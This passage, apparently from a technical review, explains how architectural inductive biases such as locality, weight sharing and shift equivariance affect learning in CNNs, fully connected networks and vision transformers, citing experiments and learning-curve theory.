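The correlation between two symbols in the tree weakens as the number of links on the path between them grows. Each extra link divides the average squared correlation by $m$. The variance of the noise in an estimated correlation is proportional to $1/n$, so each extra link multiplies the number of examples needed to detect the correlation by $m$. In the small tree, the path from the first hidden symbol to the last number has three links (D to A, A to E, E to 3), and detecting that correlation takes on the order of $v m^3$ examples.

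Consider a learner that has to discover the bottom rules separately in each part of the sequence. To use context one level further away, it must detect the correlation between more distant pairs and the last symbol. The path then goes one link further up and one link further down. To infer the structure at level $\ell$, this learner needs on the order of

$$v\, m^{2\ell+1}$$

examples. A learner that can reuse rules does better. Once it has learned the bottom rules from the nearest pair, it can replace every pair in the sequence with its hidden symbol. It can then look for correlations between these hidden symbols and the last symbol, learn the next set of rules, and apply those everywhere as well. Because it starts each search from symbols higher in the tree, each level adds only one link, and it needs on the order of

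$$v\, m^{\ell+2}$$

examples. Both expressions have the same prefactor, $1/(1-m/v)$ for pairs. With $v=16$ and $m=4$, they give the following numbers without it:

| Level $\ell$ | Context used | Without reuse | With reuse | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | last 4 symbols | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1 |
| 2 | last 8 symbols | 16,384 | 4,096 | 4 |
| 3 | last 16 symbols | 262,144 | 16,384 | 16 |

A sequence of 16 symbols contains only eight pairs, so the saving at level 3 is larger than the number of positions that share a filter. Without this sharing, distant positions provide weaker correlations and fewer useful examples.

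These numbers also predict how fast the loss falls. Let the excess loss be the difference between the network's loss and the lowest loss any predictor could reach. Each new level multiplies it by about $f = m/v$, the fraction of all possible pairs that the rules can produce. With $v=16$ and $m=4$, each level cuts the excess loss to a quarter. This takes $m = 4$ times as many examples with reuse and $m^2 = 16$ times as many without it. The exponents are therefore

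$$\frac{\log f}{\log m} = -1 \quad\text{with reuse}, \qquad \frac{\log f}{2\log m} = -\frac12 \quad\text{without.}$$

Cagnetta and colleagues trained four-layer CNNs and transformers on four-level trees, drawing new sequences at every step. The loss fell in stages as the networks began to use more distant context. The CNN's excess loss followed the predicted exponent of $-1$, and the transformer's followed the predicted exponent of $-1/2$. The CNN was trained with SGD and the transformer with Adam, but training the transformer with SGD only slowed it by a constant factor without changing the slope. The predictions also held for other values of $v$ and $m$.

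Further measurements indicated that both networks had recovered the hidden symbols. At each stage, the last layer became sensitive to replacing a hidden symbol further up the tree, but it barely changed when Cagnetta and colleagues kept the hidden symbol and expanded it with a different rule.

### Locality without sharing

Cagnetta and colleagues also trained an LCN whose connections match the tree. They used sequences with $v=24$ and $m=6$, for which the predicted exponents are about $-0.77$ with reuse and $-0.39$ without. The LCN's loss followed the CNN's through the first two stages, but its third stage took noticeably longer than the CNN's, and its fourth longer still. From then on, the LCN's curve had the same shape as the transformer's, apart from a constant factor in the number of training steps.

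Weight sharing thus changed the exponent here, whereas it only shifted the curve in Favero and colleagues' kernel model. In the kernel model, sharing reduces the training data needed by the same factor $J$ at every error, because learning one patch function does not help with learning a more complicated one. In the tree, learning each rule makes the next level easier to find, so the reduction grows by a factor of $m$ per level. The evidence for the LCN is more limited than for the other two networks, because it comes from one choice of $v$ and $m$ and the slope depends on only the last two stages.

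The transformer's slow scaling is harder to explain, because a transformer also applies the same matrices to every symbol. The theory calculates the scaling for learners with and without rule reuse, and the experiments show which calculation fits each network. The theory doesn't prove that a transformer cannot reuse rules. One plausible explanation is that attention has to learn which neighbours form a pair at each position, whereas a CNN's local connections specify the pairs in advance. If so, the faster scaling requires both locality and weight sharing.

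### Matched filters and fixed trees

The experimental setup favours the CNN. Its filters cover two symbols and move two symbols at a time, and it has one layer for each level of the tree, so its connections match the tree exactly. The transformers consist only of attention layers, without the usual small per-token networks between them. The data are synthetic, and every sequence has the same tree. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that attention might do better when the tree varies.

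*Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) studies such trees when each symbol can expand into either two or three others, so a network must also work out where each group begins and ends. When the task was to name the top symbol, the predicted growth in the number of examples needed fit both CNNs and transformers. This suggests that the CNN's better exponent does not hold for hierarchical data in general, but the change of task could also explain the difference.

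The original model also uses all its rules equally often, whereas real features vary widely in frequency. This simplification seems to matter less. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, made some rules much more common than others. This changed the shape of the learning curve for classification, but did not change the exponent of the curve for predicting the last symbol.

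## Networks that learn locality without having it built in

FCNs and vision transformers can represent the connections of a CNN, so in principle they could learn those connections from images. In most of the experiments below, the networks learn only locality, and weight sharing is either absent or built into the architecture.

### Converting a CNN to an FCN partway through training

In *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, d'Ascoli and colleagues removed the locality and weight-sharing constraints at different points in training. They trained a three-layer CNN on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs (passes through the training images) and saved copies along the way. They then converted each copy into the equivalent fully connected network (FCN) and trained it for another 100 epochs with all its weights free to change.

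The CNN reached about 72% test accuracy, and a fully connected network (FCN) that started from ordinary random weights reached 55% to 57.5%. An FCN converted from the untrained CNN reached 62.5%, so arranging random weights as convolutions helps on its own. FCNs converted after the CNN had trained for about 20 epochs ended up more accurate than the CNN, while those converted near the end of its training stayed at the CNN's accuracy. The convolutional constraints therefore matter most early in training.

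The converted networks also stayed mostly local. Their non-local weights started at zero and could have grown, but the length of the vector of these weights never exceeded 8% of the length of the vector of all weights. The ratio was about 97% in the ordinary FCN, which is weak evidence about learning because non-local weights vastly outnumber local ones from the start. The local weights in the converted networks hardly changed, so the copies of each filter at different positions remained nearly equal and the networks largely kept weight sharing too.

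The few non-local weights that did grow could greatly improve accuracy in combination with the local weights, but were useless without them. In the first layer, the non-local weights formed silhouettes of shapes from the training images, which let a unit compare the whole image with a rough template.

The pattern was similar with the Adam optimizer and with AlexNet, a larger CNN, trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. Because the conversion removes the locality and weight-sharing constraints together, it does not show which one the network needed at the start. D'Ascoli and colleagues suggested relaxing only weight sharing, which would also avoid the very large weight matrices of an FCN.

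### Local filters from a sparsity penalty

Neyshabur removed the constraints one after the other, in the deep and shallow networks whose sizes appeared earlier. These are the test accuracies after 4,000 epochs:

| Version | Deep, CIFAR-10 | Deep, CIFAR-100 | Shallow, CIFAR-10 | Shallow, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 89.8% | 62.3% | 87.1% | 62.5% |
| Locally connected | 86.1% | 55.7% | 85.9% | 62.0% |
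| Fully connected | 63.6% | 35.5% | 78.6% | 51.4% |

Removing weight sharing lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 6.6 percentage points, and then removing locality lowered it by a further 7 to 22. Removing locality first might have split the loss differently, but the comparison didn't test this because it included no network with shared filters as wide as the image. The networks also had no global pooling, and Novak and colleagues' results suggest that sharing matters less without it.

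Neyshabur then tried to make an FCN discover local connections. He started from a bound on the generalization gap that grows with the number of bits needed to describe the trained network. Weights equal to zero take few bits. Repeated weights save bits only if the pattern of repetition also has a short description, so he aimed for sparsity and did not pursue weight sharing. The bound serves only as motivation, because for the shallow CNN's 138 million weights, at 16 bits each, and 50,000 training images, it allows a gap of about 150, although an error rate cannot exceed 1.

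His algorithm, β-LASSO, updates the weights $\theta$ in two steps:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\big(\nabla f(\theta) + \lambda \operatorname{sign}(\theta)\big), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta \cdot \mathbb{1}\big[\,|\theta| \ge \beta\lambda\,\big].$$

Here $f$ is the training loss on a batch. The term with $\lambda$ pushes every nonzero weight toward zero by $\eta\lambda$, whatever its size. The second step sets every weight with magnitude below $\beta\lambda$ to zero. Since $\operatorname{sign}(0) = 0$, a zeroed weight becomes nonzero again only if a single gradient step moves it by at least $\beta\lambda$.

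On CIFAR-10, this raised the shallow FCN's accuracy from 78.6% to 82.5% with $\beta = 0$ and to 85.2% with $\beta = 50$, close to the LCN's 85.9%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 51.4% to 59.6%. The trained first layer had fewer nonzero weights than the LCN's, and its filters covered small regions of the image. The filters skipped pixels within those regions, probably because adjacent pixels carry nearly the same information. Ordinary SGD produced dense filters whose nearby weights were only correlated.

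Shuffling the pixels of all images in the same way would not change these accuracies, so the network must have learned from the data which pixels are neighbours. The penalty on absolute values also means that the lower bounds for FCNs that come from rotations do not apply to this network. Neyshabur used one piece of information about the architecture, by putting a stronger penalty on the layer that replaces the convolution.

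### Local filters from non-Gaussian images

Local filters can also arise without a penalty if the images have the right statistics. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, generated artificial 28×28 images by drawing smooth Gaussian noise $z$ and transforming each pixel:

$$x_i = \frac{\operatorname{erf}(g z_i/\sqrt2)}{Z(g)},$$

where $Z(g)$ keeps the variance at 1. If the gain $g$ is small, the image remains nearly Gaussian. A large gain pushes most pixels toward two extreme values, which creates flat regions with sharp edges. The task was to distinguish images with a correlation length of 2.8 pixels from images with one of 5.6 pixels.

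A fully connected network with 100 hidden units, trained on new images at every step, reached more than 98% accuracy. About half of its hidden units developed filters confined to a small region of the image, and the other half developed filters that combined a few waves spanning the whole image.

As a control, Ingrosso and Goldt drew Gaussian images with the same covariance as the original images in each class. The network was almost as accurate on them, but none of its filters became local. The variance spectrum therefore cannot explain the local filters. When the statistics are the same at every position, the principal components are waves that extend over the whole image.

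A model with a single hidden unit shows what is missing. If the unit's nonlinear function is a cubic polynomial and the steps are very small, its weights follow

$$\dot w_i = \sum_j \bar C_{ij}\, w_j + c_4 \sum_{j,k,l} \Delta T_{ijkl}\, w_j w_k w_l .$$

Here $\bar C$ is a weighted average of the two classes' covariance matrices, $c_4$ is a coefficient, and $\Delta T$ is the fourth-order cumulant averaged over the classes. The cumulant is the part of the average product of four pixels that the covariances do not account for, and it is zero for Gaussian images. The filter became more local as the gain increased when Ingrosso and Goldt kept both terms, but it stayed spread out at every gain when they kept only the Gaussian part.

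Intuitively, a filter that covers many flat regions adds up many nearly independent values, so its output is close to Gaussian, while a filter about as small as one region outputs values near two extremes. In the simulations, the outputs of the local units became less Gaussian as their filters shrank.

The network also approximated weight sharing. Its local filters were similar in shape to one another and to the filters of a CNN trained on the same task, and with enough hidden units their centres covered the whole input. But this took a lot of data. The training set contained 40 million 20×20 images, or 100,000 per pixel, whereas CIFAR-10 has about 16 images per input dimension. Photographs are also strongly non-Gaussian, so a shortage of data may be one reason FCNs trained on CIFAR-10 with ordinary SGD do not develop such clearly local filters.

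### Fully connected networks trained on millions of images

Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, tested how much data alone can improve an FCN's performance on photographs. They pretrained FCNs with skip connections on about 12 million labelled images, shrunk to 64×64 pixels, and then trained them further on smaller datasets. They augmented the data with random crops, mirror images and blends of two images.

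| Network and training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN, no pretraining, no augmentation | 58.1% | 30.5% | 8.7% |
| FCN, no pretraining, augmentation | 75.4% | 50.4% | 31.7% |
| FCN, pretraining without augmentation | 69.9% | 43.0% | 15.2% |
| FCN, pretraining with augmentation | 91.5% | 76.4% | 38.7% |
| Deeper FCN, pretraining with augmentation | 94.2% | 80.0% | 43.3% |
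| ResNet18, no pretraining, augmentation | 93.2% | 75.6% | 69.7% |

The deeper FCN outperformed ResNet18 on both CIFAR datasets, but only after training on 12 million additional images. ResNet18 had no pretraining, so these results show that more data can make up for the missing constraints. They don't show that the constraints are useless when both networks train on the same amount of data.

Augmentation was at least as important as the extra images. On CIFAR-10, the FCN pretrained on 12 million images without augmentation did worse than the one trained only on CIFAR-10 with augmentation. Augmentation also made the filters visibly more local. Random crops shift the image, so they give an FCN some information about which pixels are neighbours.

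The FCNs still had trouble with objects away from the centre. Averaging the deeper network's predictions over 100 random crops of each test image raised its accuracy on ImageNet from 43.3% to 51.5%. On CIFAR-10, where objects are usually centred, its accuracy rose only from 94.2% to 95.5%. Shared filters would respond to an object the same way wherever it appeared.

Another sign of these FCNs' weaker inductive bias is how their best dataset and model sizes grow with the amount of computation $C$. The best number of images grew like $C^{0.65}$ and the best number of weights like $C^{0.35}$, whereas earlier work on transformers found exponents of about 0.5 for both. With ten times the computation, an FCN should therefore train on 4.5 times as many images but have only 2.2 times as many weights.

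### Convolution as a pattern of attention

Because a vision transformer already shares weights across patches, it mainly has to learn which patches to attend to. Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2020) used learned relative position encodings to let attention layers act as convolutions. Giri (2025), in *IBiT*, describes this approach as less accurate than ordinary vision transformers.

As in the construction described earlier, each head stands for one entry of the filter and prefers a fixed offset $\Delta$. Let $\delta = j - i$ be the offset from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$, and let the attention score be

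$$-\alpha\,\|\delta - \Delta\|^2 = -\alpha\big(\|\delta\|^2 - 2\,\delta\cdot\Delta + \|\Delta\|^2\big).$$

The last term is the same for every $j$, so it cancels in the softmax. The head therefore needs only the two coordinates and squared length of each offset. On a large grid, the preferred pixel receives 32% of the attention at $\alpha = 1$, 93% at $\alpha = 4$ and 99.98% at $\alpha = 10$.

Both $\alpha$ and $\Delta$ can be trainable, so gradient descent can narrow, widen or shift the region a head attends to. The construction shows that attention can express locality, but not that training will lead to it.

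### When attention learns which patches belong together

Jelassi, Sander and Li (2022), in *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure*, proved that a vision transformer learns spatial structure through training in a simplified setting. Each image consists of $D$ patches, divided into sets of $C$. The division is the same for all images but is not given to the network. In each image, one randomly chosen set carries the signal, so all its patches contain the feature $w^\star$ with the sign of the label. Patches in the other sets occasionally contain $w^\star$ with a random sign, and every patch contains noise.

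The random features greatly outnumber the real ones, so adding up all the patches does not work. Suppose there are 16 patches in four sets. The signal set contains four features with a plus sign, and each of the other sets contains two with a minus sign. The total is $4 - 6 = -2$, which has the wrong sign. Summing each set separately, cubing the sums and then adding the results gives $4^3 + 3\cdot(-2)^3 = 40$, which has the right sign.

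The simplified transformer can do this calculation if it learns the sets:

$$F(X) = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \sigma\Big(D \sum_{j=1}^{D} S_{ij}\; v\cdot x_j\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = z^p + \nu z .$$

The exponent $p$ is odd and at least 3, and $\nu$ is small. The attention weights $S_{ij}$ come from a softmax over trainable scores $A_{ij}$, which depend only on the positions of the two patches. All patches share the feature detector $v$, so weight sharing is built in and the model has to learn only how to group the patches.

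According to the theorem, gradient descent with a number of examples polynomial in the patch dimension drives the test error toward zero. The $C$ largest scores in each row of $A$ then belong to exactly the patches in that patch's set. The proof follows training through three phases:

1. The detector $v$ aligns with the feature $w^\star$ while attention stays close to its starting values. The network still adds up all the patches and cannot classify well.
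2. The scores between patches of the same set grow much faster than those between different sets, because features in the signal set always have the same sign.
3. Once attention favours the right sets, $v$ grows again and the error falls.

Jelassi and colleagues also construct a transformer that classifies almost perfectly while its position embeddings group the wrong patches. The task therefore does not require the correct grouping, which results from gradient descent's inductive bias. The grouping also depends on the data. When all patches were independent Gaussian noise and a small convolutional network supplied the labels, a one-layer ViT reached a low test error without learning the sets. As in Ingrosso and Goldt's experiments, the inputs had to contain the structure for the network to learn it.

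Knowing the sets reduces the number of examples needed for a later task with the same sets but a different feature. If the learned attention stays fixed and only $v$ is retrained, this number grows no faster than a power of $\log D$, whereas for any method without this knowledge it grows like a power of $D$.

The theorem doesn't require the patches in a set to be adjacent. To test this, Jelassi and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure*, cut CIFAR-100 images into square blocks and rearranged them the same way in every image. A ViT with 2×2 patches was equally accurate for every block size, while the accuracy of two CNNs dropped when the blocks were small. The ViT's position embeddings showed no local pattern on the rearranged grid, but showed a clear one once the blocks were back in their original order. So a ViT learns a structure that is more general than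 locality but is local on ordinary photographs.

Attention in practice also depends on what the patches contain, which the theorem does not cover. This dependence on content appears to contribute only modestly to image classification. On ImageNet, a small ViT with attention based only on position reached 68.9% accuracy, compared with 71.9% for the standard version.

### CutMix and local attention

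Raghu and colleagues found that large ViTs develop local attention heads after pretraining on about 300 million images but not after training on ImageNet alone. In *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026) looked for a way to obtain such heads from far fewer images. They trained a ViT with 2.4 million weights, eight layers and eight heads per layer on datasets of 50,000 to 100,000 images, with each image divided into an 8×8 grid of patches.

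They varied three ingredients of modern training. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes the two labels in proportion to the areas. AutoAugment changes the colour and shape of images, and label smoothing makes the target labels less extreme. For every head, they computed the attention-weighted average distance between a patch and the patches it attends to, divided by the diagonal of the grid. The table lists this distance for the most local head under each of the eight combinations on CIFAR-100, both as a fraction of the diagonal and in patch widths.

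| CutMix | AutoAugment | Label smoothing | Accuracy | Smallest distance | In patch widths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 48.5% | 0.316 | 3.1 |
| no | no | yes | 49.2% | 0.315 | 3.1 |
| no | yes | no | 55.2% | 0.254 | 2.5 |
| no | yes | yes | 55.6% | 0.210 | 2.1 |
| yes | no | no | 55.1% | 0.021 | 0.2 |
| yes | no | yes | 55.1% | 0.024 | 0.2 |
| yes | yes | no | 60.3% | 0.009 | 0.1 |
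| yes | yes | yes | 63.4% | 0.008 | 0.1 |

The results in the table with CutMix do not overlap with those without it. Accuracy does not explain this difference, because CutMix and AutoAugment, each used alone, raised accuracy by almost the same amount. Santiago Toledo and Martínez suggest that CutMix forces the network to classify from parts of images, which favours local features. They also conclude that AutoAugment has no independent effect on locality, but it reduced the smallest distance from 0.316 to 0.254, and from 0.315 to 0.210 with label smoothing.

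The most local heads hardly combine neighbouring patches, so they work more like filters one patch wide than like 3×3 filters. Uniform attention would give a distance of 0.42, and attention only to the nearest neighbours would give 0.10. A distance of 0.008 therefore means that at least 92% of such a head's attention stays on the patch itself.

The effect was also much weaker on the other datasets. The smallest distance fell from 0.317 to 0.199 on CIFAR-10 with all the ingredients, and from 0.301 to 0.244 on Tiny-ImageNet, where simple colour changes replaced AutoAugment. Both training runs used CutMix, so CutMix does not reliably produce extremely local heads. Santiago Toledo and Martínez trained each network only once and tested the separate ingredients only on CIFAR-100, so it is unclear how well the result carries over to larger models and datasets.

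### Starting attention near a convolution

A designer can also put locality into the starting weights, which training can then remove. ConViT does this with position-based attention, which it combines with ordinary attention in a weighted sum. On ImageNet, a ConViT with 6 million weights reached 73.1% accuracy, compared with 72.2% for DeiT, a standard ViT of the same size. The comparison is not perfectly matched, because ConViT had four attention heads per layer and DeiT had three.

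Giri's IBiT keeps DeiT's architecture and multiplies the attention weights by a trainable mask. The mask starts as a Gaussian centred on each patch, so nearby patches get more weight. The mask also scales the gradients by the same factors, so attention between nearby patches learns faster at first.

A full mask for 196 patches would have 38,416 entries, but it can be stored more compactly, as the matrices for the six-pixel ring illustrate. If each row is shifted left until its diagonal entry comes first, the nonzero entries of both the locally connected and the convolutional matrix line up in three columns, so two thin matrices with three columns each can reproduce either one. For a 3×3 neighbourhood, nine columns are enough, which reduces the mask to 3,528 trainable numbers. In the convolutional matrix, the shifted rows are also identical, so a single column would be enough. Nine columns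 allow a different pattern at each position, so the mask encourages locality but does not impose weight sharing.

IBiT reached 74.2% on ImageNet, compared with 71.5% for Giri's own run of DeiT with CutMix. The mask accounts for only part of this improvement, because Giri also removed CutMix from IBiT's training. With CutMix, IBiT reached 72.2%, so the mask added 0.7 percentage points and removing CutMix added another 2.0. Giri did not report DeiT without CutMix, so DeiT might have gained from the same change.

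Giri concludes that CutMix hinders the learning of inductive biases, while Santiago Toledo and Martínez conclude that it promotes locality. Both findings can be correct, because Giri measured accuracy in a network that was already local at the start, while Santiago Toledo and Martínez measured attention distances in one that was not. A table in the second paper shows that accuracy and locality can change independently.

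### What the patch grid contributes

All these transformers still have some locality built in, because they cut the image into patches before applying attention. Bachmann and colleagues stress that using patches and sharing weights among them gives a network much more inductive bias than an FCN has. A rough comparison supports this. Santiago Toledo and Martínez's ViT reached 78.5% on CIFAR-10 with 2.4 million weights and only random crops and mirror images as augmentation. Bachmann and colleagues' FCN reached 75.4% with more than 50 million weights and stronger augmentation.

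Shrinking the patches reduces the built-in locality without affecting weight sharing. With one pixel per token, the patch matrix acts on only three colour values, and the network has to learn all spatial relations through attention. A pixel-level transformer therefore has weight sharing but no built-in locality, the reverse of the LCN.

Moving toward that limit can help or hurt. DeiT-B, as described earlier, became more accurate on ImageNet with smaller patches, but Jelassi and colleagues found that 4×4 patches worked better than 2×2 on CIFAR images. One possible reason is that smaller patches give the network more relations between patches to learn, and CIFAR has far fewer images than ImageNet to learn them from. A 32×32 image has 64 patches of 4×4 pixels but 256 of 2×2, so the number of pairs grows from 4,096 to 65,536.

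Computation is a further obstacle. A 224×224 image has 50,176 pixels, so with one token per pixel, each attention head compares about 2.5 billion pairs of tokens, up from 38,416 when each token is a 16×16 patch.

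## Equivariance and layer representations in trained networks

A convolutional layer on a ring is exactly equivariant to whole-pixel shifts, but subsampling, padded borders and nonlinear functions can all break the symmetry in practical CNNs. Researchers therefore have to measure how equivariant a trained CNN is, and whether it is more equivariant than a ViT, which has to learn the symmetry from data.

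### How a stride of two breaks equivariance

Many convolutional layers have a stride of two, so they keep only every second output. On the six-pixel ring from earlier, with the same filter $(-1, 0, 1)$, such a layer could keep only the outputs at positions 1, 3 and 5.

| Position of the bright pixel | All six outputs | Outputs kept | Sum after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $(1, 0, -1, 0, 0, 0)$ | $(1, -1, 0)$ | 1 |
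| 3 | $(0, 1, 0, -1, 0, 0)$ | $(0, 0, 0)$ | 0 |
| 4 | $(0, 0, 1, 0, -1, 0)$ | $(0, 1, -1)$ | 1 |

With a stride of two, a shift of one pixel makes the response disappear, but a shift of two pixels moves the kept outputs by one place, as equivariance requires. Each further layer with a stride of two doubles the smallest shift for which the network is exactly equivariant. In the deep CNN InceptionResNetV2, the strides multiply to 60 in each direction. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) therefore expect exact invariance for only one in 3,600 shifts.

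In signal processing, this problem is called aliasing. When a signal changes too quickly for the remaining samples to record, its fast patterns appear as false slow ones. The standard remedy is to blur the signal before subsampling it. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, applied this to CNNs by placing a fixed blur after the ReLU and before the subsampling. On the ring, a blur with weights $(\tfrac14, \tfrac12, \tfrac14)$ changes the kept outputs to $(\tfrac12, 0, 0)$ for a bright pixel at position 2 and $(\tfrac14, \tfrac14, 0)$ for one at position 3. Both sum to $\tfrac12$, so global pooling is invariant again.

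Azulay and Weiss prove that pooling is invariant to shifts whenever the features contain no frequencies too high for the remaining samples to represent. They also show that blurring cannot guarantee this invariance in a deep network, because a later nonlinearity can make the pooled sum depend on position again. For example, suppose that blurring and subsampling a feature gives a single value of 0.5 at one position and two values of 0.25 after a shift. Both sums are 0.5. If the next layer subtracts 0.3 from each value and applies a ReLU, the first sum becomes 0.2 and the second becomes 0.

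### How padding reveals absolute position

A filter at the edge of an image needs input values from beyond the border, and most CNNs fill them in with zeros. Consider a row of six pixels, all with brightness 1, and two layers with the filter $(1, 1, 1)$:

```
image            1  1  1  1  1  1
after layer 1    2  3  3  3  3  2
after layer 2    5  8  9  9  8  5
```

Although the image and the filter are the same everywhere, the values after two layers depend on how far each position is from the nearest edge. A filter with unequal weights could also produce different values at the left and right edges. Each layer of this width carries the positional information one pixel further inward, so a deep CNN can learn to treat the centre of an image differently from its edges even though it shares its weights.

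Border effects are visible in a network without subsampling. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) describes a CNN with two convolutional layers, zero padding, a stride of one and global average pooling. For 100 CIFAR-10 images and all eight one-pixel shifts, the predicted class stayed the same in 85% of cases. Most failures came from diagonal shifts. The shifts themselves probably contributed along with the padding, because each one pushed some pixels out of the image and brought in zeros on the other side.

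To study subsampling separately, *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) therefore uses padding and shifts that wrap around, as on the ring.

### One-pixel shifts in ImageNet classifiers

To test trained CNNs, Azulay and Weiss moved each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs by one pixel and counted how often the predicted class changed. In one version, they moved the frame of a crop. In another, they shrank the photograph to about 100 pixels, placed it on a black 224×224-pixel background and moved it there, so no part of the photograph was lost.

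The PyTorch version of ResNet50 changed its prediction for 6% of the images with crops and 20% with small photographs on black. The Keras version changed its prediction for 14% and 29%, respectively. The two versions have nominally the same architecture, so the difference must come from their training or from details of the software.

Azulay and Weiss found that training on random crops taught the networks to ignore small shifts mainly for images like those in the training set. Photographers tend to centre their subject and fill the frame with it, so training images tend to share this composition. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the prediction for test images that closely resembled training images, but it did so nearly 30% of the time for the least typical images.

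Removing the subsampling solved the problem on small images. A CNN trained on CIFAR-10 with a stride of one throughout was perfectly invariant for images on a black background, including sizes absent from training. Its accuracy of about 80% was similar to that of the same design with subsampling. This approach needs too much computation for large images.

### Blurring compared with data augmentation

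Blurring takes much less computation. Zhang measured consistency, which is how often a network predicts the same class for two random shifts of one image. On ImageNet, a blur five values wide raised ResNet-50's consistency from 89.2% to 91.3% and its accuracy from 76.2% to 77.0%. Doubling the number of layers instead, by using ResNet-101, raised consistency by only 0.6 percentage points.

His experiments on CIFAR-10 used wrap-around shifts, which rule out border effects, and compared the blur with data augmentation in the same 13-layer VGG network.

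| Training and architecture | Accuracy on shifted images | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| No shifts in training, no blur | 87.4% | 88.1% |
| No shifts in training, blur seven values wide | 93.0% | 98.1% |
| Random shifts in training, no blur | 93.8% | 96.6% |
| Random shifts in training, blur seven values wide | 93.2% | 98.8% |

Blurring made predictions more consistent than augmentation did, but augmentation gave slightly higher accuracy. When Zhang let training adjust the blur's weights, consistency fell again, because the training loss doesn't directly reward it.

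The gains were smaller for unusual images. When Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's ImageNet networks with small photographs on a black background, a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of the predictions.

### Half-pixel shifts and nonlinear functions

When a camera moves, an object's image can shift by half a pixel. Even a ReLU at full resolution can cause aliasing that breaks equivariance to such shifts. Squaring has the same effect and is easier to calculate. Squaring a wave with three cycles on a ring of eight pixels gives a constant plus a wave with six cycles, which eight pixels cannot distinguish from a wave with two. If the input moves by one pixel, the apparent two-cycle wave also moves by one pixel, so the layer passes any test with whole-pixel shifts. But if the input moves by half a pixel, the apparent wave is upside down compared with a two-cycle wave that has moved by half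 a pixel.

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, developed a measure that includes such errors. Let $T_t$ shift an image by a distance $t$, filling in values between pixels by interpolation. The equivariance error of a function $f$ is the average over images of the squared size of

$$\frac{d}{dt}\, T_{-t}\, f(T_t x)\,\Big|_{t=0},$$

divided by the number of outputs. If $f$ is equivariant, shifting the output back cancels the shift of the input, and the derivative is zero. Class scores have no position, so for a classifier the formula simply measures how fast the scores change as the image starts to move.

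The total equivariance error is a sum of contributions from each layer, because derivatives obey the chain rule. In CNNs, much of the error came from subsampling and nonlinear functions. In ViTs, the largest contribution came from the patch embedding, whose stride equals the patch size, and the rest was spread across the other nonlinear operations, including attention. Weight sharing therefore does not protect against the main sources of error, several of which are common to ViTs and CNNs.

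Gruver and colleagues compared 410 trained image classifiers. More accurate models had lower equivariance errors, and CNNs and ViTs of equal accuracy did not differ significantly. The pattern was similar for rotations, shearing and shifts of up to ten pixels.

Blurring before subsampling reduced ResNet-50's error, but larger models, more training data and better training procedures often reduced it more. One such procedure, which relied heavily on blending training images with one another, lowered the error of the similar ResNeXt-50 about as much as a change of architecture would. Blending images has no obvious connection to shifts.

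These comparisons show that architecture is not the main reason equivariance varies among good classifiers. They don't show that equivariance makes a classifier accurate, because better data and training could improve both. The learned equivariance also weakened on less familiar images, with larger errors on ImageNet test images than on training images, and still larger errors on medical images. The increase was similar for CNNs and ViTs.

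A low error can also be misleading. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) applied the same measure to networks that process sets of points. An untrained network got the best score because its output barely changed with its input. A network with exact rotation equivariance got the worst score because the measure assumed the wrong rule for how its features should rotate. This second problem affects hidden features more than class scores, because the correct rule for class scores is known.

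### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments have removed most of a ViT's remaining sensitivity to shifts. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) starts from XCiT-Small, a ViT variant, and compares two modifications. The first, from *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, chooses which positions to keep according to where the activations are largest, so the choice moves with the image. The second suppresses aliasing throughout the network. All shifts wrap around. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the prediction is right for every whole-pixel shift tested.

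| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Same class after a whole-pixel shift | Same class after a half-pixel shift | Accuracy under the worst whole-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-Small | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 70.9% |
| Adaptive subsampling | 81.3% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 81.3% |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 81.3% |

The first modification eliminates the whole-pixel problem but leaves some aliasing, as the half-pixel column shows. Neither modification improves accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, even with near-perfect shift invariance, where the standard model had already learned most of what it needed. The modifications help when the position is unfavourable.

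Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, measured equivariance and invariance across the layers of ResNet-18 by comparing features before and after small rotations, shifts and changes of size. Their equivariance score is high if a linear formula can predict the new arrangement of features from the old one, and their invariance score is high only if the arrangement also stays the same. From the first layers to the last, equivariance fell from about 0.95 to less than half that, while invariance rose from 0.11 to about 0.3. Both scores settled within the first 10 of 200 training epochs.

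Adding similar transformations to the training images raised the equivariance score in deep layers from 0.45 to 0.62 and the invariance score from 0.28 to 0.41. The architecture was the same in both cases, so the training data caused the difference.

### Comparing layers with centered kernel alignment

Two layers, or two networks, usually have different numbers of units, so it isn't possible to compare their activations one by one. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares which images the layers treat as similar. Run $n$ images through both layers and store the activations in matrices $X$ and $Y$, with one row per image. The matrices $XX^T$ and $YY^T$ then contain the dot products between all pairs of images. After subtracting the means of their rows and columns, call them $K$ and $L$. In its linear form, CKA is the cosine of the angle between them:

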